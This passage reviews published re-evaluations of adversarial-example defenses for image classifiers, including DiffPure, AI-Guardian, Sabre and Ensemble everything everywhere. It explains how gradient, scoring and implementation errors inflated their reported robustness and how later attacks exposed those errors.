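The most useful cases are two defenses that nobody had broken yet, because the researchers had to apply the test without hindsight. One was a training method from 2021 that uses a second model as a teacher. The original attack found the planted example only 4% of the time, so the researchers checked the code. The network's batch normalisation layers rescale values using averages over groups of images. The program should have frozen those averages for the evaluation but kept updating them, so the model changed during the attack. After the researchers fixed this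 and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack got a perfect score on the test and reduced the defense's accuracy from 60.15% to 1% or less.

The other was ML-LOO, a detector whose designers had attacked only the classifier. Their attack scored 26% on the regular test and 63% on the inverted one. Zimmermann and colleagues wrote an attack that fools the classifier while matching the features of an ordinary image, much like the attack on The Odds are Odd. The new attack scored 99% on the test and reduced accuracy from the published 99% to below 12%.

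Two flawed evaluations passed the binarization test, and Zimmermann and colleagues call these results "false positives". For EMPIR, the attack was sound, but the designers' program used it to move images away from the model's predicted class instead of the correct one, so it sometimes corrected images the model had already misclassified. The binarization test cannot detect this error because the new model always classifies the original image correctly. For feature scattering, random guessing found an adversarial example more than 75% of the time, so passing meant little, and raising the number of inner points to 9,999 did not make the test hard enough.

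An attack can also fail the test and still break the defense, as four of the thirteen stronger attacks from later re-evaluations did. One of the four was the attack on mixup inference, which Tramèr and colleagues had themselves said could be better. A failed test therefore means that a stronger attack probably exists, which matters less when the current attack has already refuted the defense's claim.

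The test's false alarm rate is harder to estimate, because all thirteen original evaluations were flawed. Nine later attacks passed the test, which is reassuring, but all nine had broken their targets. An attack on a truly robust model would be a better trial, because it would show whether the test passes an evaluation that correctly reports robustness of, say, 50%.

The tester can also influence the result by choosing how hard to make the test. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack almost always succeeds. They then compare the attack with random guessing and reject it if the gap is small. On one defense, a harder test lowered the scores of two weak attacks while a strong one kept a perfect score, so adjusting the difficulty helps separate weak attacks from strong ones. But a designer who wants to pass has an incentive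 to make the test too easy, and a reader would need the random-guessing score to notice.

The test needs changes for models without a normal last layer, and may not work at all for some, such as generative classifiers. Zimmermann and colleagues present it as a necessary condition and hope that designers of unusual defenses will write similar tests. Its main advantage is that designers can run it before publication, on the attack that their paper will report.

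### A plausibility check for detectors

Claims about detectors can also be checked without running an attack. In 2022, Tramèr proved that if a detector withstands changes of up to ε, then there exists a classifier that withstands changes of up to ε/2. The result suggests that robust detection is not much easier than robust classification.

Suppose a model accepts an unaltered image x and classifies it correctly, and that it rejects or correctly classifies every image within ε of x. An attacker changes x by at most ε/2 to produce x′. The defender can classify x′ by searching all images within ε/2 of it for one that the model accepts, then returning the model's answer for that image.

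The search always finds an image, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x′. Any image it finds is within ε/2 of x′ and therefore at most ε from x. The detector accepted that image, and by assumption every accepted image within ε of x gets the right class, so the answer is correct.

Nobody could run this classifier, because it would have to search an astronomical number of images, but a reviewer can ask whether such a classifier is plausible. ML-LOO's published figure was 99% at 8/255, and Zimmermann and colleagues tested it at a setting where it rejects 5% of harmless images. If both numbers are right and those rejections count as failures, the classifier would be at least 94% accurate under any change of up to 4/255. The leading model on RobustBench is slightly less than 94% accurate even on unaltered images.

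A detector's designers may therefore have claimed a far larger advance than they intended, and a reviewer can work that out from the figures in the abstract. Their claim could still be true, because a robust classifier might exist that is too slow to use.

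## Diffusion-based purification re-evaluated, 2022 to 2026

By 2022, purification had a poor record, from PixelDefend to Yoon's purifier. Many researchers blamed the defenses' generative models, which were not good enough at producing images. Diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step, had just surpassed older generative models. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, a purifier built from a diffusion model.

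### How DiffPure purifies an image

The designers of a diffusion model add noise to training images and train a network to estimate how to remove it. Starting from pure noise, the network can then produce a new image in many small steps. DiffPure starts partway:

1. Add random noise to the input, up to a time t* on a scale from 0 (no noise) to 1 (nothing but noise).
2. Remove the noise in small steps until time 0, adding a little fresh noise at each step.
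3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

Step 1 needs only one formula,

x(t*) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε

where x is the input, ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and α shrinks from 1 towards 0 as t* grows. For CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, Nie and colleagues set t* to 0.1 and removed the noise in 100 steps. With the usual noise schedule, α is then about 0.90, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32 on pixel values that run from −1 to 1. The attacker can change each value by at most 0.063 on that scale, so the noise is typically about five times larger than the perturbation.

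Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distribution of attacked images closer to that of clean ones. Noise also destroys the content of the image, so the amount added, which is set by t*, has to be a compromise. Because the proof concerns whole distributions, it does not guarantee that the network will restore a particular attacked image to one the classifier labels correctly.

The method has real attractions. It works with an existing classifier, without retraining, and it does not assume a particular kind of attack.

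### The original evaluation

Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure reached 70.64% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. The best adversarially trained network of the same architecture reached 65.24% without extra training data. With a larger classifier, DiffPure reached 71.29%.

The hard part of the attack was computing gradients, because ordinary differentiation keeps the intermediate values of every denoising step in memory, so 100 steps take about 100 times as much memory as one. Designers of earlier purifiers had avoided the problem by using BPDA or black-box attacks. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which stores almost none of these values. It starts from the purified image and solves a second equation in the opposite direction, reconstructing the noisy images and computing the gradient as it goes. The gradient would be exact if the steps were infinitely small, but a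 computer takes finite steps, so the reconstructed images can drift away from the original ones.

This evaluation was much more serious than most of those examined in the earlier re-evaluations. Nie and colleagues averaged each gradient over 20 random draws, after checking that using more than five made no difference under the ℓ∞ threat model. They ran both the standard and randomised versions of AutoAttack and reported the lower result. They compared the adjoint gradient with the correct gradient in a one-dimensional example, where the error shrank with the step size. They also ran Square Attack separately. It failed, leaving accuracy at 85.42%, which seemed to rule out gradient masking.

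None of these checks could detect a bad gradient in the full system. A one-dimensional example with a known formula is far simpler than a neural network that runs 100 times. The number of draws may have stopped mattering because something else limited the attack. Gradient-free attacks are weak against randomised models.

When Nie and colleagues removed the fresh noise from step 2, accuracy under attack fell from 70.64% to 39.86% with the same diffusion model. They took this as evidence that randomness makes the defense stronger. In hindsight the result looks suspicious, because the randomness could equally have made their attack weaker.

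### Lee and Kim's re-evaluation

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced the adjoint method with a "surrogate process". A diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so the attacker can differentiate through a shorter version of the defense that fits in memory. Their surrogate for DiffPure took 20 steps instead of 100. They used it only to compute gradients and tested the resulting adversarial images on the full defense.

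They ran PGD for 200 steps, with 20 random draws at each step, on 512 CIFAR-10 images with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The table gives DiffPure's accuracy in their tests and in the original ones.

| Tested by | Attack | Source of the gradient | Smaller classifier | Larger classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | BPDA | identity function | 81.40% | – |
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack | adjoint method | 70.64% | 71.29% |
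| Lee and Kim | PGD | adjoint method | 74.38% | – |
| Lee and Kim | AutoAttack | surrogate | 63.60% | 66.06% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD | surrogate | 46.84% | 51.13% |

For the smaller classifier, changing the source of the gradient lowered the result under PGD by 27.5 points. Switching from AutoAttack to PGD with the same surrogate lowered the result by 16.8 points.

Lee and Kim also tested a version of DiffPure without the fresh noise and with only ten denoising steps, few enough to compute exact gradients. Accuracy under PGD was 70.47% with adjoint gradients and 35.96% with exact gradients. This comparison is the clearest evidence against the adjoint method because it uses no surrogate.

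Other purifiers fared worse. Lee and Kim measured 24.06% robust accuracy for GDMP, which steers the denoising to keep the result similar to the input, down from 75.59% under BPDA. GDMP did better without the steering, at 38.44%, although the steering was meant to help. With a different measure of similarity, it kept only 6.88%. Steering may hurt because an image that stays close to the attacked input can also keep the attack. For Yoon's purifier, Lee and Kim measured 33.48%, close to the 33.7% that another team found in 2022.

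BPDA did badly because the identity function approximates these purifiers poorly. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) shows that, unlike blurring or JPEG compression, the purifiers change the structure of even an unaltered image.

Lee and Kim then proposed their own defense, which purifies the image eight times with increasing amounts of noise. They reported 55.82% robust accuracy with the smaller classifier, nine points above DiffPure and about ten below a good adversarially trained network under PGD. This figure deserves the same suspicion as the ones they corrected. They tried several surrogates and reported the worst result, but all the surrogates drastically simplified the defense. The strongest had only seven denoising steps, while the defense runs 470 and combines ten such runs by vote.

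### Errors in the gradients

Lee and Kim's surrogate approximates the gradient, and coarser approximations made the attack weaker. DiffPure's accuracy under attack was 46.84% with 20 surrogate steps, 50.12% with 10 and 62.93% with 4. An exact gradient might therefore lower accuracy below 46.84%.

Checkpointing lets an attacker compute exact gradients without running out of memory. The attacker runs the defense once, storing only the image at each denoising step, then works backwards, recomputing one step at a time to recover the values needed for that step's gradient. This takes roughly one extra run of the defense. *ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) used checkpointing on DiffPure with the larger classifier and measured 45.83% robust accuracy, compared with Lee and Kim's 51.13%.

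Checkpointing is easy to get wrong, however. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, report problems in every earlier implementation and provide a corrected one. Some of the problems are:

- A widely used software library rounds the time values, so the recomputed steps can happen at slightly different times from the original ones.
- In steered purifiers, the recomputation may use different random numbers from the original run.
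- Earlier code ignored the path by which the input affects the steering, which is itself often a gradient and so has to be differentiated a second time.

Some recent purifiers start from pure noise and use the input only for steering, so code that omits the steering gives the attacker no useful gradient. The rounding problem is more like an ordinary bug, and a designer could easily introduce it while following every item on the 2019 checklist.

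Too few random draws also weaken the attack. The noise in an averaged gradient shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so going from 20 draws to 128, as Kassis and colleagues did on CIFAR-10, cuts it by a factor of about 2.5. This was feasible because they processed the draws in parallel and stopped the attack on each image once it succeeded.

In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue that averaging is itself a problem, because the gradients from different draws can point in conflicting directions. Their attack concentrates on the purifications that look vulnerable. Kassis and colleagues disagree, having found that specialized attacks such as DiffHammer and the earlier DiffAttack did worse than standard ones once the gradients were computed correctly. They also found a bug in DiffHammer's gradient code.

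The evidence that too few attack steps inflated the figures is weaker. Lee and Kim ran PGD for 200 steps and AutoAttack for 100, but the two attacks also differ in other ways, and Wang and colleagues report good results within 10 to 30 steps. AutoAttack may have performed poorly because it adjusts its step size according to whether the loss is improving, and a randomised defense makes the loss vary even when the input stays the same. But Kassis and colleagues found that AutoAttack with corrected gradients did significantly better than earlier attacks had, so bad gradients may partly explain why Lee and Kim recommended PGD instead.

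Kassis and colleagues also offer a theorem, which they describe as proof that these attacks target the diffusion model rather than the classifier, but this description overstates it. The attacker changes only the input, not the diffusion model's parameters, and the theorem amounts to the claim that correct gradients let the attacker steer the purifier towards images that the classifier gets wrong. The result still matters because DiffPure's supporters had assumed that the purifier could only produce natural, harmless images. Nie and colleagues had tried attacking the diffusion model alone, but their loss rewarded any large change to its output, whether or not it made the classifier err. That attack left 85.04% accuracy, against 75.91% for the same attack on the whole defense.

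### Scoring a defense that answers at random

DiffPure may classify the same attacked image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Most evaluations purified the final attacked image once and recorded the answer, a practice Kassis and colleagues call statistically invalid.

If an attacked image fools the defense with probability p on each run, the defense withstands it on one run with probability 1 − p and on N runs in a row with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The table shows the chance that the tester counts the image as a success for the defense under each of four scoring methods.

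| Chance of error per run | One run | Any error in ten runs counts as a break | Majority of eleven runs | Only ten errors in ten runs count as a break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 60% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 20% | 80% | 11% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 60% | 40% | 0.01% | 25% | 99% |
| 95% | 5% | almost 0% | almost 0% | 40% |

Athalye and colleagues used the rule in the last column in 2018. Wang and colleagues, followed by Kassis and colleagues, use the rule in the third column. The same attack on the same defense can therefore appear to fail or succeed, depending on the rule.

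Single-run scoring fairly estimates how often the defense survives one attempt with the images that the attack produced, so calling it "statistically invalid" is too harsh. One run is weak evidence about any one image, but over 512 images the randomness largely averages out, leaving a standard error of about two percentage points. The estimate does not cover an attacker who can try again.

Whether an attacker can keep trying depends on the threat model. Wang and colleagues typically allow ten attempts, as on a login page that then blocks the user. Kassis and colleagues point out that spammers and phishers face no such limit. They are right that a designer who claims a randomized defense is robust should state how many attempts the claim covers.

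Counting any error as a break can be misleading, because a randomized defense sometimes misclassifies unaltered images too. The top row could describe an unaltered photograph, which would count as broken 40% of the time without any attack. If the tester checks ten runs after every attack step, the total may reach 1,000 runs, and an error rate of 0.5% per run would then produce at least one error more than 99% of the time. *Keep It Real* (2025) notes that its diffusion purifier can misclassify images that it otherwise classifies correctly. A fair test would give unaltered images the same number of runs as attacked images and report the results for both.

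Kassis and colleagues found that robust accuracy fell below 17.19% with corrected gradients and the stricter scoring. The difference from Lee and Kim's 46.84% does not reflect the improved attack alone, because the scoring rule also changed.

As a remedy, Kassis and colleagues suggest purifying several copies of the input and taking a majority vote. Voting protects against occasional wrong runs, as the 20% row shows, but makes results worse for images that most runs already get wrong, as the 60% row shows. This may be why Lee and Kim, who scored single answers, found that voting raised accuracy on unaltered images but left robust accuracy about the same. Kassis and colleagues compared voting with their stricter rule and found a partial but meaningful gain.

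### What it costs to attack one image

The following numbers are for one image under Lee and Kim's settings for DiffPure. The last column is for the same attack, but with exact gradients through all 100 denoising steps. The column for an ordinary classifier is also based on 200 steps of PGD.

| | Ordinary classifier | DiffPure, surrogate | DiffPure, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack steps | 200 | 200 | 200 |
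| Random draws per step | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Denoising steps per draw | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| Passes through the denoising network | 0 | 80,000 | 400,000 |
| Passes through the classifier | 200 | 4,000 | 4,000 |

A pass through the denoising network also takes longer than one through the classifier. Nie and colleagues timed one classification at 0.055 seconds without DiffPure and 10.56 seconds with it, on a V100, a graphics processor for machine learning. Multiplying by 20 draws makes each exact attack step about 3,800 times as expensive as a step against the bare classifier. At those speeds, the 200 forward computations for the bare classifier take 11 seconds, and the 4,000 for DiffPure take nearly 12 hours. (Both figures leave out the backward computations, and processing many draws at once would shorten the second.)

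Lee and Kim report that an experiment with 30 denoising steps in the gradient took almost ten days on one A100, a newer processor. If it covered their usual 512 images, that is about 28 minutes per image. At the same rate, 100 steps would take more than a month, not counting the extra computation for checkpointing. Testing all 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set would take about 20 times as long.

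Lee and Kim made greater compromises on ImageNet, where they ran PGD for only 20 steps and could fit no more than ten denoising steps in memory. DiffPure's robust accuracy under this attack was 38.71%, close to the 40.93% that its designers had claimed at 4/255 for the same classifier architecture. This result does not show that the ImageNet claim was sound, because the attack was much weaker than the one that had refuted the CIFAR-10 claim.

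The computing time is mainly a problem for evaluators. An attacker who wants one particular image misclassified may need half an hour on one processor, which is unlikely to deter him. A researcher measuring how often the attack succeeds has to run it on hundreds of images, and repeat the run after every change to the attack.

### How much robustness is left

Diffusion purification still provides some robustness. The undefended classifier has 0% accuracy under AutoAttack, while DiffPure keeps about 46% in single-run tests with much better gradients than the original tests used. Even the version with less randomness kept 35.96% under an attack with exact gradients. Lee and Kim's results were also consistent with one of the original claims, since they measured 79.45% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, slightly above the 78.58% that Nie and colleagues had reported.

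Some related defenses also have proven guarantees. They combine diffusion models with randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and guarantees that the majority answer stays the same for any change to the input below a certain size. According to Kassis and colleagues, the guarantees cover only small ℓ2 changes and need thousands of runs per input. They don't apply to DiffPure as originally proposed, but they show that adding noise and then denoising can provide genuine robustness.

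Most of the other evidence favours the sceptics. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification: A Stochastic Perspective* (2024) attributes the robustness mainly to randomness, which keeps the attacker from finding a good direction, rather than to removal of the perturbation. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* also suggests that purifiers rarely restore the original image's response and more often smooth the perturbation into something else. An attacker can overcome randomness by averaging over more draws, so this protection depends on how much computation the attacker can use.

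*Keep It Real* reports poor robustness in a small test of a purifier that could be attacked properly. The purifier used only nine denoising steps, few enough to make ordinary differentiation possible. The paper estimated worst-case accuracy at 14.1% after 100 steps of PGD, which took two days on two A100s. A nine-step purifier may be weaker than DiffPure, so the figure does not transfer directly.

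Purification also compares badly with adversarial training. When Lee and Kim put a purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier, its accuracy under PGD fell from 69.03% to 58.24%, and to 52.97% with more noise. Nie and colleagues had reported that the same kind of combination improved robustness. The original claim that DiffPure outperforms adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has therefore failed, whatever DiffPure's true accuracy turns out to be.

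Kassis and colleagues go further and say that their last attack reduces robustness to about 0%, even with a majority vote. This attack makes smooth, low-frequency changes across many neighbouring pixels, which denoising does not easily remove. But it limits the changes by a measure of how similar two images look to people, not by 8/255 per pixel value. By advertising protection against unseen threats, the designers of diffusion purification had encouraged the idea that it stops attacks in general. The attack refutes that idea, but not the ℓ∞ figures. Under the ordinary limits, Kassis and colleagues themselves found that voting preserved some robustness.

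Later designers have responded with new purifiers. *TARO* (2026) confirms that two standard purifiers keep 0.0% accuracy under the low-frequency attack and proposes a successor that keeps substantially more. Its designers ran that test themselves on 64 images, so the margin of error is up to about 12 points either way. *NADD* (2026) claims 44.23% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack. After DiffPure, readers can judge little about such a figure from the attack's name unless the designers also explain how they computed the gradients, how many draws they averaged and how many attempts they allowed.

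## Three defenses broken in 2023 and 2024

DiffPure was hard to test because exact gradients took so much computing time. For three other defenses from the same period, researchers found the errors with existing techniques, and some of the errors were visible in the published plots. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P), a leading computer-security conference, accepted AI-Guardian in 2023 and Sabre in 2024. The third, "Ensemble everything everywhere", was a 2024 workshop paper, and the first re-evaluation of it also contained a serious mistake.

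### AI-Guardian

A backdoor is a hidden rule, trained into a model, that changes the model's answer when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Attackers normally plant backdoors, but in *AI-Guardian* (Zhu, Zhang and Chen, 2023) the defender plants one and keeps the trigger secret.

The trigger consists of a mask M, which is 1 for pixels to keep and 0 for pixels to overwrite, and a pattern Z to write over them. Adding it to an image x gives

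t(x) = M · x + (1 − M) · Z

The defender also chooses a secret permutation P of the classes and trains a network f so that f(x) = y on ordinary images and f(t(x)) = P(y) on images with the trigger. To classify an image, the defender adds the trigger, runs the network and reverses the permutation:

g(x) = P⁻¹( f(t(x)) )

For example, if P turns 3 into 7, the network labels a handwritten 3 with the trigger as "7", and the defender translates this back to "3". Adding the trigger was supposed to disable adversarial changes made to fool f on the plain image.

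Zhu and colleagues reported that AI-Guardian cut the attack success rate from 97.3% to 3.2% while lowering ordinary accuracy by 0.9% and adding almost no running time. They listed the need to keep the trigger secure as a limitation, and reported that existing methods for detecting backdoors or reconstructing a model's training inputs could not recover the trigger.

Under their threat model, the attacker has the network f and its gradients, and can send images to the defended system g and see its logits. The attacker does not know M, Z or P. Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, recovered all three:

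1. To find the mask, he queried g with an all-black image and with 784 images that each had one white pixel, one for every pixel of an MNIST digit. If the output did not change, the trigger overwrote that pixel.
2. To find the permutation, he used f alone. The network had learned that a fixed pattern turns a 3 into a 7, so a single change that turns many 3s into 7s is easier to find than one that turns them into another class. He ran ten steps of PGD for each pair of classes and took the easiest target for each class.
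3. To find the pattern, he simulated g with a guess for Z and adjusted the guess by gradient descent until the outputs matched. Each query returns ten numbers, so about 80 queries are enough for 784 unknown values, and he could reuse the answers from the search for the mask.

Each step worked perfectly on all 100 models Carlini trained to test it. Once the attacker knows the secrets, AI-Guardian is an ordinary network open to white-box attack. On the official models, with a budget of 0.25, the attack made the model output the attacker's chosen wrong class 92% of the time and cut accuracy to 0%. Carlini describes this as robustness falling from a claimed 98% to 8%. The 8% seems to be the share of images for which the attack failed to produce the chosen class, although the model misclassified those too.

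GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, wrote most of the attack code, but Carlini had to know which attack to ask for, and he fixed some simple bugs by hand. His published transcript includes several false starts, which he attributes to his own bad ideas, such as trying to recover the pattern before the permutation. He was certain he could have written the code faster himself.

According to Carlini, AI-Guardian's designers acknowledged that the attack works. They had given him their code, discussed the defense with him and commented on drafts of his paper.

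Carlini chose AI-Guardian partly because its evaluation looked obviously wrong. Attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time at a budget of 2.0, although a budget of 1 is enough to replace any image with any other. In a later blog post, *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, Carlini (2024) points to a budget of 2.5 on the same kind of plot. On MNIST, one attack's success rate fell from 20% at a budget of 0.75 to less than 10% at 1.0.

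Zhu and colleagues also reported that an attacker who could overwrite the central 90% of an image succeeded less than 15% of the time. The blog post calls this result impossible, but Carlini's 2023 paper calls it exceptionally unlikely, since a model could in theory classify images by their borders. It is hard to see how a model could do that on MNIST, where almost every digit lies entirely inside the central area.

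### Warning signs in the Sabre paper

*Sabre* (Diallo and Patras, 2024) is a kind of purification. It filters an image's frequencies, reconstructs the image and passes the result to an ordinary classifier.

Their results included a figure that no correct evaluation could produce. As Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, points out, they reported 92.66% accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.5. The true figure cannot be higher than about 10%, because the attacker can turn every digit grey. (His blog post says "over 60%", which is just as impossible.)

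Diallo and Patras also reported 83% accuracy on unaltered images and 94% under attack. An attacker can always submit the original image, so robust accuracy cannot be higher than ordinary accuracy on the same images. They replied that Sabre had removed noise from the inputs and so made them easier to classify. Carlini answered that, if so, an attack that returned the image unchanged would be stronger than the attacks they had used. The noise removal might explain the 94%, but that figure is still not a valid measure of robustness.

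The paper also used ME-Net as a baseline, although Tramèr and colleagues had broken it in 2020.

### Four versions of Sabre's code

The high figures came from a mistake in how the attack computed gradients. Diallo and Patras's code applied BPDA to Sabre's entire image transformation, replacing a usable gradient with a worse approximation. Carlini edited one line to remove the BPDA wrapper, and Sabre's accuracy fell to 0%.

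Diallo and Patras told Carlini that their released code was incomplete, and they published a new version that rounded the pixel values, a step their paper had not described. The attack now needed BPDA for that step, but the new code did not use it. Carlini added the missing wrapper, again by editing one line. He reports that this brought accuracy below baseline levels, but on MNIST the attack success rate was only 21%.

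The rounding code, which Carlini reproduces in his blog post, suggests why Sabre was more robust on MNIST. It sets the number of decimal places based on ε. At the usual MNIST ε of 0.3, it rounds to whole numbers, so every pixel becomes black or white. An attacker can then flip only pixels that start between 0.2 and 0.8, and most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1. The remaining robustness therefore probably came from turning the digits black and white, which a designer could do without the rest of Sabre.

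At 8/255, the usual budget for CIFAR-10, the code rounds pixel values to one decimal place. A value of 0.14 becomes 0.1, but if an attacker raises it to 0.16, it becomes 0.2. Rounding turns a change of 0.02 into a change of 0.1, so it can even help the attacker on colour photographs.

Carlini sent this attack to Diallo and Patras around late March 2024. They replied that the rounding needed another adjustment for CIFAR-10. He emailed them six times over the next six weeks but received neither the code nor a description of the change. He also asked the conference's program chairs for help, without success. He published his findings on 6 May, two weeks before the conference, and received new code about three weeks later. The new code changed roughly 300 lines, again in ways the paper had not described. He commented out one line to disable a rounding step during the attack, and accuracy fell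 to 0% again.

The July 2024 revision of Carlini's paper covers a fourth version, which he broke by reversing the attack's steps. Since reversing them worked, the original steps must have been moving images towards the correct answer. This is the same kind of error as the dropped minus sign in the two-input example.

Carlini reports that Diallo and Patras defended leaving the additions out of their paper by saying that the details were not fundamental to the method and that space in a conference paper is limited. He objects, convincingly, that if the rounding was unnecessary, Sabre was insecure without it, and if it was necessary, the paper should have described it. Most of this account of the correspondence comes from Carlini, but his code changes are short enough for anyone to check.

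His attack on the original code is the one that refutes the published claim, because the later versions were effectively new defenses that the paper's figures could not support. In November 2025, the computer-science bibliography dblp still listed Diallo and Patras's paper without a retraction notice, though a correction may exist elsewhere.

### How Ensemble everything everywhere works

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) made a more plausible claim. Its defense partly imitates human vision, in which small eye movements keep shifting the image on the retina. The model copies each 32 × 32 image at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, adds random noise, shifts and colour changes, and gives all four copies to one network.

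The model also takes predictions from layers inside the network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had found that if an attack makes a network classify a dog as a car, most of the earlier layers still represent a dog. They therefore trained a small classifier on each layer and combined the results with a rule they call CrossMax:

1. For each layer, subtract its highest class score from all its scores.
2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives it.
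3. For each class, keep the k-th highest score, and predict the class for which this is largest.

Suppose that k is 2 and that an attacker has badly fooled layer C on a photograph of a cat. These scores are invented:

| | Cat | Dog | Horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Layer B | 4 | 3 | −2 |
| Layer C | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| Average | 3.3 | 8.3 | 0.3 |
| CrossMax | 0 | −1 | −2 |

Averaging lets layer C decide the answer, and the model predicts "dog". CrossMax still predicts "cat".

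The same example suggests how CrossMax can mask gradients. Raising layer C's dog score from 20 to 30 does not change the final scores, so the attacker learns nothing about that layer from the gradient. When another layer's score becomes the second highest, the gradient suddenly depends on different layers. If the scores were averaged instead, every layer would always contribute to the gradient.

### The original evaluation

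Fort and Lakshminarayanan ran the version of AutoAttack for randomised models, with a budget of 8/255. They reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 for their best model without adversarial training, which combined three separately trained networks. With light adversarial training, the figures rose to about 78% and 51%. The leading models on RobustBench had 73.71% and 42.67%.

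The CIFAR-10 results were based on only 128 images, which gives a margin of error of seven or eight points either way. That is larger than the apparent lead over RobustBench's best model.

The scoring also seems to have favoured the defense. Their table lists 37.32% for AutoAttack's last attack in the same row as the 48% for CIFAR-100. The 48% is apparently the accuracy when the model classified the finished adversarial images again with fresh random noise. An accuracy of 37.32% would put the model below the RobustBench leader.

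Fort and Lakshminarayanan had another reason to trust their results. When they optimised an image so that the model would assign it to a particular class, people could recognise that class in it. This seemed to show that an attacker could follow the model's gradients, at least over long distances. They proposed that a model whose adversarial examples usually make sense to people will also be robust. They also tested variants of CrossMax and concluded that it was very unlikely to be masking gradients by accident.

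### The re-evaluation and its own bug

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, first checked whether the original attack could have worked. They plotted the loss around an image and found a surface full of spikes. Holding the random choices fixed made the surface much smoother but left a significant local minimum, where an attack could get stuck. They then ran the binarization test, in which the original attack succeeded 60% of the time, far below the required 95%.

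They trained the defense with its designers' public code and measured 61.8% on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack. The larger models behind the 72% and 78% claims were not public, so these re-tests do not apply to them directly. Zhang and colleagues then built up their own attack one step at a time, on 100 images from each dataset:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.9% | 64.1% |
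| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy that averages the layers, transferred to the defense | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with a different loss and more steps and random draws | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Combined with a similar attack based on APGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Replacing CrossMax with an average made the biggest difference on CIFAR-10. The researchers searched for adversarial examples on this simpler version of the defense and then tested them on the full defense, so they did not need CrossMax's gradients. They reported average accuracy over ten runs and did not count every occasional error as a break, so strict scoring cannot explain the drop in accuracy.

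The result also weakens the argument that interpretable images are evidence of robustness. ME-Net had also produced recognisable images and had little robustness under adaptive attack.

An earlier version of the re-evaluation, from November 2024, reported accuracy close to zero. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found that the attack had exceeded its budget. The attack ran PGD in up to 20 rounds, and each round could change the image by up to 8/255. Each round measured the change from the previous round's output instead of the original image, so the changes added up. When Fort ran the code, the largest change was about 16/255 after two rounds and 31/255 after four. After 20 rounds it could reach 160/255.

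Zhang's team acknowledged the mistake within days, in December 2024, and thanked Fort in the corrected paper. For that version, they saved the finished adversarial examples to disk and used a separate program to test them against the original images and the original defense. They also added results from Schlarmann, Croce and Hein, who had evaluated the defense independently. The APGD attack in the table exceeds the budget by up to three times early in its search but returns within it before finishing.

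Fort accepts that the defense is somewhat vulnerable but calls its robustness "non-trivial". He attacked a stronger version within the proper budget and measured more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a result he calls preliminary. If the accuracy was near 20%, his attack also removed more than half of the robustness claimed for that dataset.

He also argues that some successful attacks should not count as failures of the defense, because they change what people see. At a lecture, he showed two attacked images and a short list of possible classes. The audience mostly agreed with the model, calling a house a road and the sea a mountain. This is weak evidence because he used only two images and restricted the possible answers, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their adversarial changes were interpretable. Fort's argument may justify choosing a different budget in future, but he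 and Lakshminarayanan made their original claim at 8/255.

### Which guideline would have exposed each error

All three evaluations broke some of the 2019 guidelines, but in different ways.

| Defense | Recommended check | What the designers did |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Guardian | An attack with no limit should always succeed | ran it and published a failing result |
| AI-Guardian | Nobody should be able to extract a secret by querying the system | relied on existing recovery methods |
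| Sabre | Accuracy should fall to chance at a budget of 0.5 | ran it and published a failing result |
| Sabre | Use BPDA for components without a useful gradient | applied it to the wrong component |
| Ensemble everything everywhere | Average over random choices | ran AutoAttack's randomised version |
| Ensemble everything everywhere | Design an attack for this particular defense | relied on AutoAttack |

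The AI-Guardian and Sabre papers already included the results needed for the easiest sanity test, and those results were evidence against the defenses. The same was true of the 2019 paper on the error-correcting codes defense.

Carlini says that AI-Guardian's designers did not try to extract the secret by querying the model. They had tried existing methods of recovering a trigger, but an attacker who can compare the plain network with the defended system has a much easier job. Under the guidelines, designers should consider exactly what the attacker can see, which in this case included both the plain network and the defended system.

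Sabre's designers used BPDA, a recommended technique, but applied it incorrectly. They could have caught the original error by running the attack both with and without BPDA and keeping whichever result was worse for the defense. They also treated AutoAttack as evidence of robustness to adaptive attacks, so they only nominally met the requirement to test against such attacks.

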